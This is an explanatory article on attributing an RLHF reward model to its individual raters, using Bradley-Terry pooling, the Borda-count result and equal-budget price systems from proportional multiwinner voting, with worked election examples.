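# Equal-budget price systems as a way to attribute a reward model to its raters

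## What does it mean to attribute a reward model to individual raters?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The higher the number, the more likely people are to prefer that response. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people, called raters (or annotators or labelers in many papers), to judge a language model's outputs. They then fit a reward model to those judgments and adjust the language model until it tends to produce responses that score well. Raters often disagree, but a single reward model has to represent them all. Attributing the model to its raters means working out how much each of them shaped its scores.

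How much each rater shaped the reward model can mean two things, and the same rater can score high on one and low on the other. Following a judgment from the rater's screen into the model helps show why.

### From comparisons to a score

A rater usually sees one prompt and two responses. In the set-up that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes, the responses appear side by side and the rater picks one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Many datasets keep only which response the rater preferred.

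Some of these choices are easy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, warning that this might be out of date. The rater preferred the second answer, and few people would disagree. Other choices divide people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some users want a religious reply and others want secular comfort. Its survey of 15,000 people in five countries found wide differences of this sort within every country.

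To turn wins and losses into scores, developers normally use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance. A lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two points 88 percent. Training then looks for the scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, a sum over every recorded comparison, where $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^-$ the other one:

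$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big)$$

A comparison that the model gets right by two points adds 0.13 to the loss, and one it gets wrong by two points adds 2.13. The size of a comparison's gradient with respect to the scores equals one minus the probability the model already assigns to the rater's choice. A judgment that the model predicts with 95 percent confidence therefore barely changes the scores, while a surprising one changes them much more. This means a rater's effect depends on what the other raters chose.

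Each term in the sum contains a prompt, a winner and a loser, but not the person who chose between them. This is pooled training, which fits one reward model to all raters' comparisons without recording who made which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context", meaning something that affects the judgments but is never given to the model as input. Its example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention it less, and the students who need it lose out.

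Rater identities are sometimes missing from the training data itself, and without them no method can attribute anything to a particular rater. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses one public dataset with rater IDs (MultiPref) and one without (HelpSteer2), and notes that many open preference datasets omit them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each rater's labels separately, partly for transparency, and cites an analysis finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

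### What pooling does to disagreement

In an idealised case, pooled training on conflicting judgments ranks responses exactly by Borda score. This score comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule, and here it is the probability that a random rater prefers the response to another drawn at random from the candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for RLHF, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Zermelo.

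The result holds for one prompt at a time, under demanding conditions. The share of raters who prefer each response in every pair must be known, as if from unlimited data, and both responses in a pair must come from the same distribution. The model must be free to give each response any score, and the loss must have a finite minimum. At that minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, so each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Since the predicted win rate rises with the model's score, the model ranks the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

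*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three possible answers: red, green and blue. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red comes first overall even though three of the five people prefer blue. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The fitted model predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer red to blue, but only 40 percent do.

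This happens because of green. With only red and blue on offer, blue wins by three to two, and adding green doesn't change how anyone ranks those two. But the two red-first raters put green above blue. Had they ranked blue second, blue would have gained two wins and beaten red by 8 to 7. This is why Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport. A red-first rater who likes blue second can help red by ranking green above blue.

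Sometimes no set of scores can fit all the comparisons. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three responses where two-thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. Fitting these majorities would require a score gap of $\log 2$ in each comparison, but the gaps around the cycle must sum to zero, so any set of scores fails to fit at least one majority.

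Real reward models meet the idealised conditions only roughly. They are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons, and one network has to score every response to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, for a reward linear in fixed features, the fitted model can rank a response below another that every rater likes less. Many developers also replace split judgments with the majority's choice before training. This moves the result towards a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Under that rule, blue wins the colour example. The Borda result is therefore a good guide to how pooling tends to work, but a poor basis for deducing whose preferences prevailed in any particular model.

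### Two questions under one name

One reading of attribution is causal. It asks what would change if a rater's data were absent. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write this as

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[B(\theta^{\text{cf}}) - B(\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the actual model, $\theta^{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual model and $B$ is whatever behaviour one wants to explain. Much of the literature removes one training example at a time, but nothing in the idea requires that. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution for any subset of the training data by deleting the subset and retraining. *GUDA* (2026) does the same for groups of data behind diffusion models, a type of generative model. For a rater, the subset is everything that person labelled.

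The formula gives a definite answer only after someone chooses the behaviour, the intervention (deleting the data or giving it a little more weight) and the retraining procedure. Li and colleagues tested these choices on a small image classifier for which they could compute the counterfactuals precisely. Removing examples and reweighting them gave different rankings of which examples mattered most, and so did different measures of behaviour. Each ranking was correct for the choices behind it, so estimation error doesn't explain the differences.

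In the second, representational reading, attribution means measuring whose preferences the outcome reflects and how strongly. This requires no retraining, only comparing the given outcome with what each person wanted. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) study this for elections in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*. They ask how over- or underrepresented each voter is, how voters influenced the winners, which voters mattered for a given winner, and what justifies leaving a losing candidate out. They distinguish this from the older approach of measuring a voter's influence by the chance that the voter is pivotal, because being pivotal does not explain how the outcome represents the electorate.

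The colour example is small enough to compute both answers. The model's verdict on a pair is the response it scores higher. With all five raters, the verdicts are red over blue, red over green and blue over green, and red leads blue by 0.31 points. The next step is to delete one rater and refit the model.

| Rater's ranking | Verdicts the rater agrees with | Red's lead over blue once one such rater is gone | Top response then |
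|---|---|---|---|
| red, green, blue (2 raters) | 2 of 3 | −0.42 | blue |
| blue, red, green (3 raters) | 2 of 3 | +0.76 | red |

If the behaviour we want to attribute is which response ranks first, each red-first rater is decisive and each blue-first rater has no influence. If it is the size of red's lead, all five raters influence it, with the two groups acting in opposite directions. Yet every rater agrees with exactly two of the three verdicts, so by that admittedly crude measure all five are equally well represented.

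A rater's causal influence on the model can differ widely from how much the model reflects that rater's preferences. If a hundred raters answer every question alike, deleting any one of them leaves the pooled proportions unchanged, so in the idealised setting each has zero causal influence, even though the model reflects the preferences of all hundred. Conversely, a rater who clicks at random can shift the scores without having any preference for the model to reflect.

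That last case is a worry for the representational question, which assumes that preferences lie behind the labels. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments after three days and picked the same side in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels come from people with no real opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's view of what counts as harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

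### Who wants which answer

Anyone looking for bad data wants the causal answer. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions, which approximate the effect of changing the data without retraining, to estimate how much individual comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset hurt a reward model's performance on a set of trusted examples. Human checkers judged 47 of 100 comparisons that the method flagged to be mislabelled. An audit may also need causal answers. For example, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in raters' condition while they work could distort their labels, and whether the distortion could survive into the trained model.

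Pay is less clear-cut. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies how to assess preference raters and give them incentives, and it seems natural to pay people for what their labels contribute. But a company that paid each rater strictly by the effect of deleting that rater's data would pay nothing to the hundred raters who agree. That seems wrong, since the company needs them as a group.

For fairness, the representational answer is usually the relevant one. A group of raters that loses a conspicuous verdict may still have got its way on many others, which a tally of single defeats would miss. Boehmer and colleagues make the same point about city budgets: residents of a district that received no project may have had their full share of influence through projects elsewhere. Their kind of explanation is also practical for outside auditors because it needs people's preferences and the outcome, and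 works even when the decision process is secret.

Which question matters more depends partly on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three: raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. If raters merely extend the designers' judgment, it is hard to see why equal representation among them would matter, and the designers mostly need to know whose labels are making the model depart from that judgment. If raters have authority, a rater whose preferences are never reflected in the outcome has grounds for complaint, however good the model is.

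### Approval ballots and committees

The tools for the representational question come from multiwinner voting, the study of elections that fill several places at once. Each voter $i$ submits an approval ballot, the set $A_i$ of candidates that the voter approves. The winners form the committee $W$. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) illustrates the central difficulty with 100 voters and three seats. Sixty-six voters approve candidates a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Electing the three candidates with the most approvals gives {a, b, c}, which leaves 34 voters without an approved winner. Electing {a, d, e} gives everyone at least one approved winner, but a single voter gets as many seats as 66 others. The committee {a, b, d} is more proportional, since about two-thirds of the voters get two of the three seats. A price system makes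 this kind of judgment precise by giving voters virtual money to spend on the winners they approve.

Approval ballots are easy to fill in but leave out a lot. Voters cannot rank the candidates they approve or ask for two of them to be elected together. The ballot also doesn't show whether a voter dislikes an unapproved candidate or has no view.

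## How does an equal-budget price system explain a collective choice?

Suppose every voter receives the same amount of virtual money, every seat on the committee costs the same, and voters may spend only on candidates they approve. A committee is priceable if the voters could have bought it on these terms and no losing candidate's supporters would have enough left over to buy that candidate a seat. The payments explain the choice by showing how much each voter spent on each winner. The idea comes from *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019).

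### The five conditions

Give each of $n$ voters a budget of 1. A committee $W$ is priceable if there are a price $p > 0$ and payments $p_i(c) \ge 0$, from voter $i$ to candidate $c$, such that:

1. Voters pay only for candidates they approve: $p_i(c) = 0$ whenever $c \notin A_i$.
2. No voter spends more than the budget: $\sum_{c} p_i(c) \le 1$ for every $i$.
3. Every winner collects exactly the price: $\sum_i p_i(c) = p$ for every $c \in W$.
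4. Losers collect nothing: $\sum_i p_i(c) = 0$ for every $c \notin W$.
5. The supporters of a loser hold at most the price in unspent money: $\sum_{i:\, c \in A_i} r_i \le p$ for every $c \notin W$, where $r_i = 1 - \sum_{c' \in W} p_i(c')$ is voter $i$'s residual.

Condition 1 ties money to preferences, so a payment always means a voter got something they wanted. Condition 2 gives every voter the same spending power, and condition 3 makes every seat cost the same amount. Condition 4 requires any money that bought no winner to appear as a residual.

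Condition 5, residual stability, is the main constraint on which committees a price system can support. Without it, a price close to zero would support any committee whose members each have at least one supporter. With it, a low price is a problem because it leaves voters with enough money to have bought more. The condition allows the residuals to equal the price so that it can handle ties. If two voters each approve a different candidate and there is one seat, the winner's supporter can pay at most 1 and the other voter still has 1, so the price must be exactly 1. A strict inequality would rule out both possible committees.

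The earlier three-seat election illustrates the conditions, where 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e.

- **{a, b, c}** is not priceable. The 66 voters have to pay for all three seats, so the price is at most 22. But d's supporters still hold 33.
- **{a, d, e}** is not priceable either. A single voter has to pay for e, so the price is at most 1, and the 66 voters have at least 65 left with which to buy b.
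- **{a, b, d}** is priceable at any price from 22 to 33. At 33, each of the 66 voters pays 0.50 for a and 0.50 for b, each of d's supporters pays 1 for d, and e's lone supporter keeps 1.

All five conditions are linear in the price and the payments, so for any committee, solving a linear program either finds a price system or shows that none exists.

Some authors fix the price at 1 and adjust the budget instead. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, split a total budget $B$ equally, so that each voter holds $B/n$. Boehmer and colleagues also use a price of 1, partly because they let budgets differ between voters and recover them from the outcome. When budgets are equal, the two forms differ only in units, because dividing every amount by $p$ turns a budget of 1 and a price of $p$ into a budget of $1/p$ and a price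 of 1. For example, a budget of 1 and a price of one half become a budget of 2 and a price of 1. All five conditions still hold after the division, and each voter's share of each winner's price stays the same.

Peters and Skowron prove that when each voter approves all of one party's candidates and no others, the priceable committees are exactly those selected by the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to turn party votes into parliamentary seats. This standard is stricter than guaranteeing each party its proportional share rounded down. Dong and Peters give an example with two seats and two parties, one with 100 voters and the other with a single voter. Rounding down guarantees the large party only one seat, so it allows each party to get one. But the lone voter can pay at most 1 for a seat, and at that price the large party's voters have 99 left after buying theirs. They could afford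 the second seat too, so the split is not priceable.

### Equal power is not equal welfare

Priceability follows the idea behind one of two rival rules for proportional elections, both proposed by Nordic mathematicians in the 1890s as Sweden moved towards universal suffrage. That idea, from Edvard Phragmén's 1894 rule, is to spread voting power evenly. Thorvald Thiele's 1895 rule, now called Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), scores committees by how many approved winners each voter gets. A voter adds 1 point to a committee's score for the first approved winner, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the highest total wins.

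Peters and Skowron distinguish the two rules with an election that has six voters, 15 candidates and 12 seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all approve $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, and each also approves one candidate of their own ($c_4$, $c_5$ and $c_6$ respectively). Voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve three candidates whom no one else approves.

| | Voters 1–3 | Voters 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Phragmén: seats for the group | 6 | 6 |
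| Phragmén: approved winners per voter | 4 | 2 |
| Thiele: seats for the group | 3 | 9 |
| Thiele: approved winners per voter | 3 | 3 |

Phragmén's committee is priceable at a price of 1/2 per candidate. Voters 4, 5 and 6 each buy two candidates alone, which uses their whole budget of 1. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each pay 1/2 for their own candidate and 1/6 towards each of the three shared ones, which also comes to 1. All six voters spend the same amount, but the first three each get twice as many approved winners as the others because they split the price of the shared candidates.

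Thiele's committee can't have a price system. Voter 4 alone has to pay for three winners from a budget of 1 unit, so the price is at most 1/3. The first three voters together pay for only three seats, which costs them at most 1 of their 3 units. At least one of them therefore has at least 2/3 of a unit left, enough to buy that voter's own losing candidate twice.

There is still a good argument for Thiele's choice. Both committees produce 18 approvals in total, but Thiele's spreads them evenly. Replacing $c_6$ in Phragmén's committee with voter 4's third candidate would reduce voter 3's approved winners from four to three, raise voter 4's from two to three, and leave every other voter's number unchanged. Someone who cares about equal satisfaction should want that swap, but it takes a seat from a group that had paid for it, so someone who cares about equal power should not.

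The conflict goes beyond these two rules. A rule is welfarist if it ranks committees only by the number of approved winners each voter gets. Peters and Skowron prove that no welfarist rule can both always choose a priceable committee and never choose a committee when another is better for some voters and worse for none. Their proof uses two elections with 12 voters and 57 seats. In one election, every priceable committee gives six of the voters four or five approved winners each and the other six at least seven on average. In the other election, the two groups are reversed. Both patterns are possible in both elections, so to choose a priceable committee each time, a welfarist rule would have to prefer each pattern to the other.

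When used for attribution, a price system measures each voter's power over the outcome, not how pleased each voter should be with it. Two voters who spend the same amount can fare very differently.

### Two procedures that produce payments

Phragmén's sequential rule generates a price system as it runs. Every voter earns money continuously at the same rate, starting from zero. As soon as the supporters of some candidate together have the price $n/k$, where $k$ is the number of seats, they buy that candidate and their balances return to zero. Everyone else keeps their savings. The rule stops when it has filled all $k$ seats.

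Peters and Skowron illustrate it with 15 voters and four seats, so the price is 3.75. The first 12 voters approve $c_1$ and $c_2$, the first 10 approve $c_3$, and the last 10 approve $c_4$ and $c_5$. The 12 supporters of $c_1$ can afford it once each voter has earned 0.3125. They could also have bought $c_2$, but Peters and Skowron break the tie in favour of $c_1$. The last 10 voters buy $c_4$ next, helped by the savings of voters 13 to 15, who paid nothing for $c_1$. The supporters of $c_2$ then buy it, followed by the supporters of $c_5$. By the end, each voter has earned about 1.11 and paid as follows.

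| Voters | $c_1$ | $c_4$ | $c_2$ | $c_5$ | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.31 | – | 0.48 | – | 0.32 |
| 6–12 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 13–15 | – | 0.59 | – | 0.51 | 0 |

These payments meet all five conditions, with 1.11 as the common budget. The supporters of the losing candidate $c_3$ together hold about 1.58, well below 3.75. In any election, if a loser's supporters held more than the price at the end, the rule would have elected that candidate earlier. Phragmén's rule therefore always returns a priceable committee, so every election has one.

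The second procedure, which Peters and Skowron called Rule X and others now call the Method of Equal Shares, hands out all the money at the start. Each voter gets 1, and a candidate again costs $p = n/k$. At every step, the rule looks for the candidate whose supporters can raise the price while keeping the largest individual contribution as small as possible. Formally, if $b_i$ is the money voter $i$ has left, it picks the candidate with the smallest $q$ for which

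$$\sum_{i:\, c \in A_i} \min(q, b_i) = p.$$

Each supporter then pays $q$, or everything they have left if that is less.

In the 15-voter election, the first 12 voters buy $c_1$ and $c_2$ for 0.3125 each and have 0.375 left. Now $c_3$, $c_4$ and $c_5$ all have $q = 0.375$. If the tie-break favours $c_3$, its 10 supporters spend all their remaining money on it, and voters 11 to 15 have exactly enough left to buy $c_4$. If the tie-break favours $c_4$, nobody can afford another candidate and the rule stops with three winners. Running Phragmén's rule from the remaining balances can fill the empty seat without losing priceability.

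If the Method of Equal Shares buys $c_3$ third, it elects $c_1, c_2, c_3$ and $c_4$, while Phragmén's rule elects $c_1, c_2, c_4$ and $c_5$. Both committees are priceable, so an equal-budget price system can justify a committee without showing that it was the only fair choice.

### What priceability guarantees

Priceability implies proportional justified representation (PJR). A group of voters is large enough to deserve $\ell$ seats if it has at least $\ell \cdot n/|W|$ members. If the members of such a group all approve the same $\ell$ candidates, PJR requires the committee to contain at least $\ell$ candidates whom at least one member approves.

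Suppose the committee contains only $\ell - 1$ such candidates. The group has then spent at most $(\ell - 1)p$. Since all voters together must be able to pay for the whole committee, $p$ is at most $n/|W|$. The group began with at least $\ell n/|W|$, so it has at least $p$ left. It has strictly more than $p$, because money left over means that $p$ is below $n/|W|$. But at least one of the group's shared candidates lost, and its supporters could afford it, which violates residual stability. Dong and Peters note that priceability also implies a stronger version, PJR+, in which the group only has to agree on a single losing candidate.

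A committee can meet this guarantee and still serve individual voters poorly. Peters and Skowron give an example with as many voters as seats, say ten. All ten voters approve the same ten candidates, and each also approves one personal candidate whom nobody else likes. Electing the ten personal candidates is priceable, since each voter spends 1 on their own candidate. Every voter then has one approved winner, whereas electing the shared candidates would have given each voter ten.

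Two stronger properties rule out electing the ten personal candidates. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that at least one member of the group in the PJR definition personally approves $\ell$ winners. The core is stronger than EJR, and a committee is in it if no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to elect a smaller committee that every member of the group prefers.

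Peters, Pierczyński and colleagues find in *Market-Based Explanations of Collective Decisions* that the rule that picks the priceable committee with the most total approvals still violates EJR. Phragmén's rule violates EJR too, while the Method of Equal Shares satisfies it. Some of the fairness that people associate with price systems therefore comes from how a procedure spends the money, and an auditor can't establish that fairness by checking only the five conditions.

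*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that every election has a committee in the core, which had been an open question for years. The Lean proof assistant has checked the proof. It also uses payments from equal budgets of 1, but with different rules. Each winner may collect at most $q = n/k$, the number of voters who deserve one seat, and winners may collect different amounts. The supporters of each loser must together hold less than $q$ in reserve. A new condition requires every voter to keep a reserve at least as large as their biggest single payment.

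To see why the reserve matters, suppose a group wants to replace the committee with a set $T$ that all its members prefer. Suppose also that each member keeps paying for the old winners that are in $T$, and offers their whole reserve to each new candidate they approve. Every member gains more approved candidates than they give up, and the reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each member's offers add up to at least 1, and the group's offers add up to at least its size. But no candidate in $T$ can receive more than $q$ in offers, and the new ones receive less, so $T$ must contain more candidates than the group's share of the seats.

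Becker and colleagues also translate Thiele's rule into payments by having each voter divide their budget equally among their approved winners and their reserve. In the six-voter election, everyone then pays 1/4 for each approved winner and keeps 1/4. Each of the three candidates shared by the first three voters receives 3/4, although $q$ is only 1/2, so these voters overpay for them under Thiele's committee.

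### Stable priceability

Residual stability checks only whether voters could buy something with their leftover money. It ignores whether they spent the rest well, which is how ten voters can each end up paying full price for a personal candidate. Peters, Pierczyński and colleagues close this gap with stable priceability. Their full definition considers any group of voters who might stop paying for some winners and buy any set of losers instead. They prove that it is enough to check one loser at a time. Alongside the first four conditions, the test is

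$$\sum_{i:\, c \in A_i} \max\Big(r_i,\ \max_{a \in W} p_i(a)\Big) \le p \qquad \text{for every } c \notin W.$$

Each supporter of a losing candidate $c$ can offer either their unspent money or the most they pay for any one winner, whichever is larger. They can offer that payment because swapping the winner for $c$ leaves them with as many approved winners as before. In the example with ten personal candidates, each voter pays $p$ for their own winner, so each could offer at least $p$ for a shared candidate. The offers total at least $10p$, far above the price, so the committee fails the test.

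Stable priceability implies the core, and therefore EJR. It also guarantees that if a group deserves $\ell$ seats and agrees on $\ell$ candidates, its members approve at least $\ell - 1$ winners on average, about twice what EJR or the core alone can guarantee. It is easier to verify than the core because the test is another linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Checking whether a given committee is in the core is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

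The condition is closely related to Lindahl equilibrium, from the economics of public goods. Everyone shares a public good such as street lighting in the same quantity, so prices vary from person to person instead. In equilibrium, each person, given their own prices, chooses the same bundle of goods as everyone else, and the producer can't make more money by supplying a different bundle. Duncan Foley showed in 1970 that when goods are divisible, such an equilibrium always exists and lies in the core.

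Because candidates can't be elected in fractions, an equilibrium can let the producer collect more than a candidate costs. Peters, Pierczyński and colleagues describe two voters who both approve candidate *a*, while each also approves one candidate that the other does not. The voters have enough money for all three candidates, yet electing *a* alone can be an equilibrium, with the producer collecting almost twice what *a* costs. Peters and colleagues therefore also require that the producer collect no more than the cost, and they prove that the remaining equilibria are exactly the committees that satisfy a slightly stricter form of stable priceability.

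The drawback is that some elections have no stable priceable committee of the required size. In experiments with synthetic and real ballots, Peters, Pierczyński and colleagues could usually come close, for example by finding a stable priceable committee slightly larger than required. If an auditor tests a committee and it fails, the reason may be the ballots, because it's possible that no committee of that size would have passed.

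### Who pays for a shared winner

Even a stable price system can divide a winner's price very unevenly among voters. An example Phragmén published in 1899 shows how much this matters. In Peters and Skowron's version, there are five seats, 3,000 voters approve a consensus candidate a and four candidates of a large party, and 1,000 voters approve a and four candidates of a small party. Phragmén's rule elects a, three candidates of the large party and one of the small party, whereas Thiele's rule elects a and all four candidates of the large party. Phragmén thought this a very serious flaw in Thiele's rule, because it penalises a small party for supporting a joint candidate.

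Yet a price system can support Thiele's committee here if the price is 750 and the small party's voters pay for a by themselves, at 0.75 each. The large party's voters then spend all their money on their own four candidates. The small party's voters have 250 left, too little for another seat. The committee even passes the stability test, because the most they could offer one of their own candidates is 750, exactly the price. All voters nominally have equal power, but a quarter of them pay the whole price of a candidate everybody wanted.

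Peters, Pierczyński and colleagues noticed the same problem in a smaller election, where a stable price system supports a committee that gives six voters six approved winners each and three voters only three. Their remedy, balanced stable priceability, requires everyone who pays for a candidate to pay the same amount, and gives voters no credit for winners they didn't pay for. The arrangement in Phragmén's example is not stable under these rules. If all 4,000 voters shared the price of candidate a, each would pay less than 0.19. The large party's voters are paying 0.25 for each of their own candidates, so they would prefer to give one up for a share in a, and the small party's voters would prefer the lower payment.

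A variant of the Method of Equal Shares returns exactly the committees that satisfy the balanced condition, and these committees always satisfy EJR. But again, some elections have no such committee of the required size. The balanced version is useful for attribution because voters who pay for the same winner get equal credit for it. Ordinary priceability allows any split, including the one in the table above, where some supporters of $c_4$ pay twice as much as others.

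### Small changes to a ballot

Because voters share costs, it matters which winners a voter approves as well as how many. Dong and Peters show that priceability can fail after a voter swaps approval of one winner for approval of another, even if nothing else changes.

In an election with four voters and two seats, $c_1$ and $c_2$ win. Voter 1 approves $c_2$, voter 2 approves $c_1$ and $c_3$, voter 3 approves $c_2$ and $c_3$, and voter 4 approves only $c_3$. If each voter has a budget of 1 and each seat has a price of 1, voter 2 can pay for $c_1$ and voter 3 for $c_2$. The supporters of $c_3$ then have only voter 4's single unit left, which residual stability permits. If voter 3 approves $c_1$ instead of $c_2$, voter 3 still has one approved winner, but only voter 1 can now pay for $c_2$, so each voter's budget must be at least the full price of a seat. The three supporters of $c_3$ then hold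 at least three times that price between them and can spend it only on $c_1$. They have at least twice the price left over, which violates residual stability, so the committee is no longer priceable.

This is a defect if representation means only the number of approved winners, because nothing important has changed and so the verdict shouldn't change either. If representation means a share of power over the outcome, the swap matters, because three voters who could have helped pay for two winners can now help pay for only one. Even then, it is awkward that the explanation depends so heavily on one approval when voters may have been close to indifferent.

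Dong and Peters show that a priceable committee stays priceable when voters approve additional winners, since the old payments still work, and when losing candidates drop out. But it can stop being priceable when voters cut their ballots down to a few of the winners they had approved. Every candidate those voters still approve has been elected, but other voters may have to cover what they had been paying for the winners they dropped.

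### Voting receipts

Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money, has made payments visible to voters. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a trial in the Swiss city of Winterthur, where a panel of 38 residents chose among 121 proposals for cultural projects and awarded CHF 378,901 to 43 of them. The panel used a version of the Method of Equal Shares adapted to projects with different costs. Half of the virtual money was split equally among the residents. The other half went to eight shared goals, such as community and support for newcomers, with larger budgets for the goals the panel considered more important. Small groups of residents decided how well each project served a goal.

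Afterwards, participants could inspect voting receipts, which listed how much individuals and goals had paid towards each project. For example, a puppet theatre that planned to tour the city's neighbourhoods by bicycle cost CHF 14,893. It received points from 17 individual voters and from the groups, and neither would have been enough alone.

The receipts made the result easy to trace, but not everyone understood it. The organisers revealed the outcome late in the day and had little time to explain it. In a survey of 32 participants, several asked for clearer explanations, and one said they didn't quite understand the method but were glad that it somehow took everything into account. Most were satisfied with their opportunities to take part, so trust in the process may not have depended on following the calculation.

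The payments on Winterthur's receipts determined which projects won, which isn't true of most price systems. When a committee was chosen by another procedure, a price system is a reconstruction. It shows that voters with equal budgets could have bought the outcome, often in more than one way, but it can't show that equal influence produced it.

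## How can a reward model's verdicts be treated as things raters buy?

No published study appears to have applied a price system to a reward model's verdicts. The nearest proposal comes from Dominik Peters, who suggests in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treating each RLHF prompt as a round of voting and tracking each rater's votes across prompts. If 60 percent of raters dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them, deciding each prompt separately gives the majority its way every time, while a proportional rule would favour emojis on about 40 percent of prompts. That proposal changes what goes into training. Explaining an existing reward model is a different task, and the method for it has to combine published definitions that nobody has yet tested together on real raters.

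### From verdicts to a committee

The auditor chooses an audit set of $m$ pairs, each with one prompt and two responses. All $2m$ responses become candidates, and each rater approves the one they prefer in every pair. The reward model's verdicts, one per pair, form the committee. The five conditions for a price system then apply unchanged, with raters as the voters and verdicts as the winners.

*A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) studies elections of this form, called public decisions, in which candidates come in separate pairs and one from each pair must win. Approving one response in a pair also means voting against the other, whereas an ordinary approval ballot leaves it unclear whether a voter opposes the candidates they didn't approve.

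The exception is a rater who finds the two responses about equally good. If that rater approved both, their money would count under residual stability towards overturning a verdict they are happy with. It seems safer to let them abstain on that pair, although they then can't help pay for the verdict.

### Top-ranked responses and written principles

An auditor could instead treat every response to a prompt as a candidate and the highest-scoring one as the winner. This is closer to what matters in training, where the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) opens with an example of this kind, in which half of the annotators always rank the most concise response first, a third prefer the most detailed, and a sixth prefer the most cautious. Picking the most popular first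 choice for each prompt gives the same half their favourite every time.

With more than two responses, a ranking doesn't show which ones a rater would accept, so the auditor has to choose a cutoff. A rater's second choice may be nearly as good as the first on one prompt and useless on another. Hazon and colleagues therefore ask whether one sequence of winners can be proportional for every possible cutoff, and the answer depends on how freely the cutoffs may vary:

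- With a single cutoff for all raters and prompts, some sequence always satisfies PJR, the guarantee that priceability implies in committee elections.
- If the cutoff may change between prompts, that remains true only for groups that agree on every prompt.
- If each rater may have a separate cutoff for each prompt, even the weakest guarantee they study can be impossible.

*MILP the Gap* (2026) describes a version of this test for price systems, called rank-priceability. For every cutoff $r$ and every losing candidate, the test takes the voters who rank that candidate in their top $r$ and adds their unspent money to what they paid for winners outside their top $r$. The total must not exceed the price. The test counts money spent on those winners because a voter who helped buy their fifth choice could have put that money towards their second.

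Language models also tend to generate clusters of near-identical responses, which can split the support of like-minded voters, as Freedman (2026) notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. A strict cutoff makes this worse, because raters who would accept any response in the cluster approve different ones.

Raters could also buy written principles, such as "be concise" or "give sources". An explanation in these terms would be easier to read than a list of hundreds of verdicts. But a reward model produces scores, so the auditor would first have to infer which principles those scores follow, and could get them wrong before any rater has bought anything.

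Principles are also hard to treat as separate purchases. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared two methods for deriving a constitution, a list of principles for an AI system to follow. Participants showed little preference between the methods when they judged the principles one at a time, but they preferred one method on every dimension when they compared whole constitutions. An approval ballot on single principles would not have shown that preference. Principles can also overlap. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that two ways of selecting principles both produced lists with several very similar entries.

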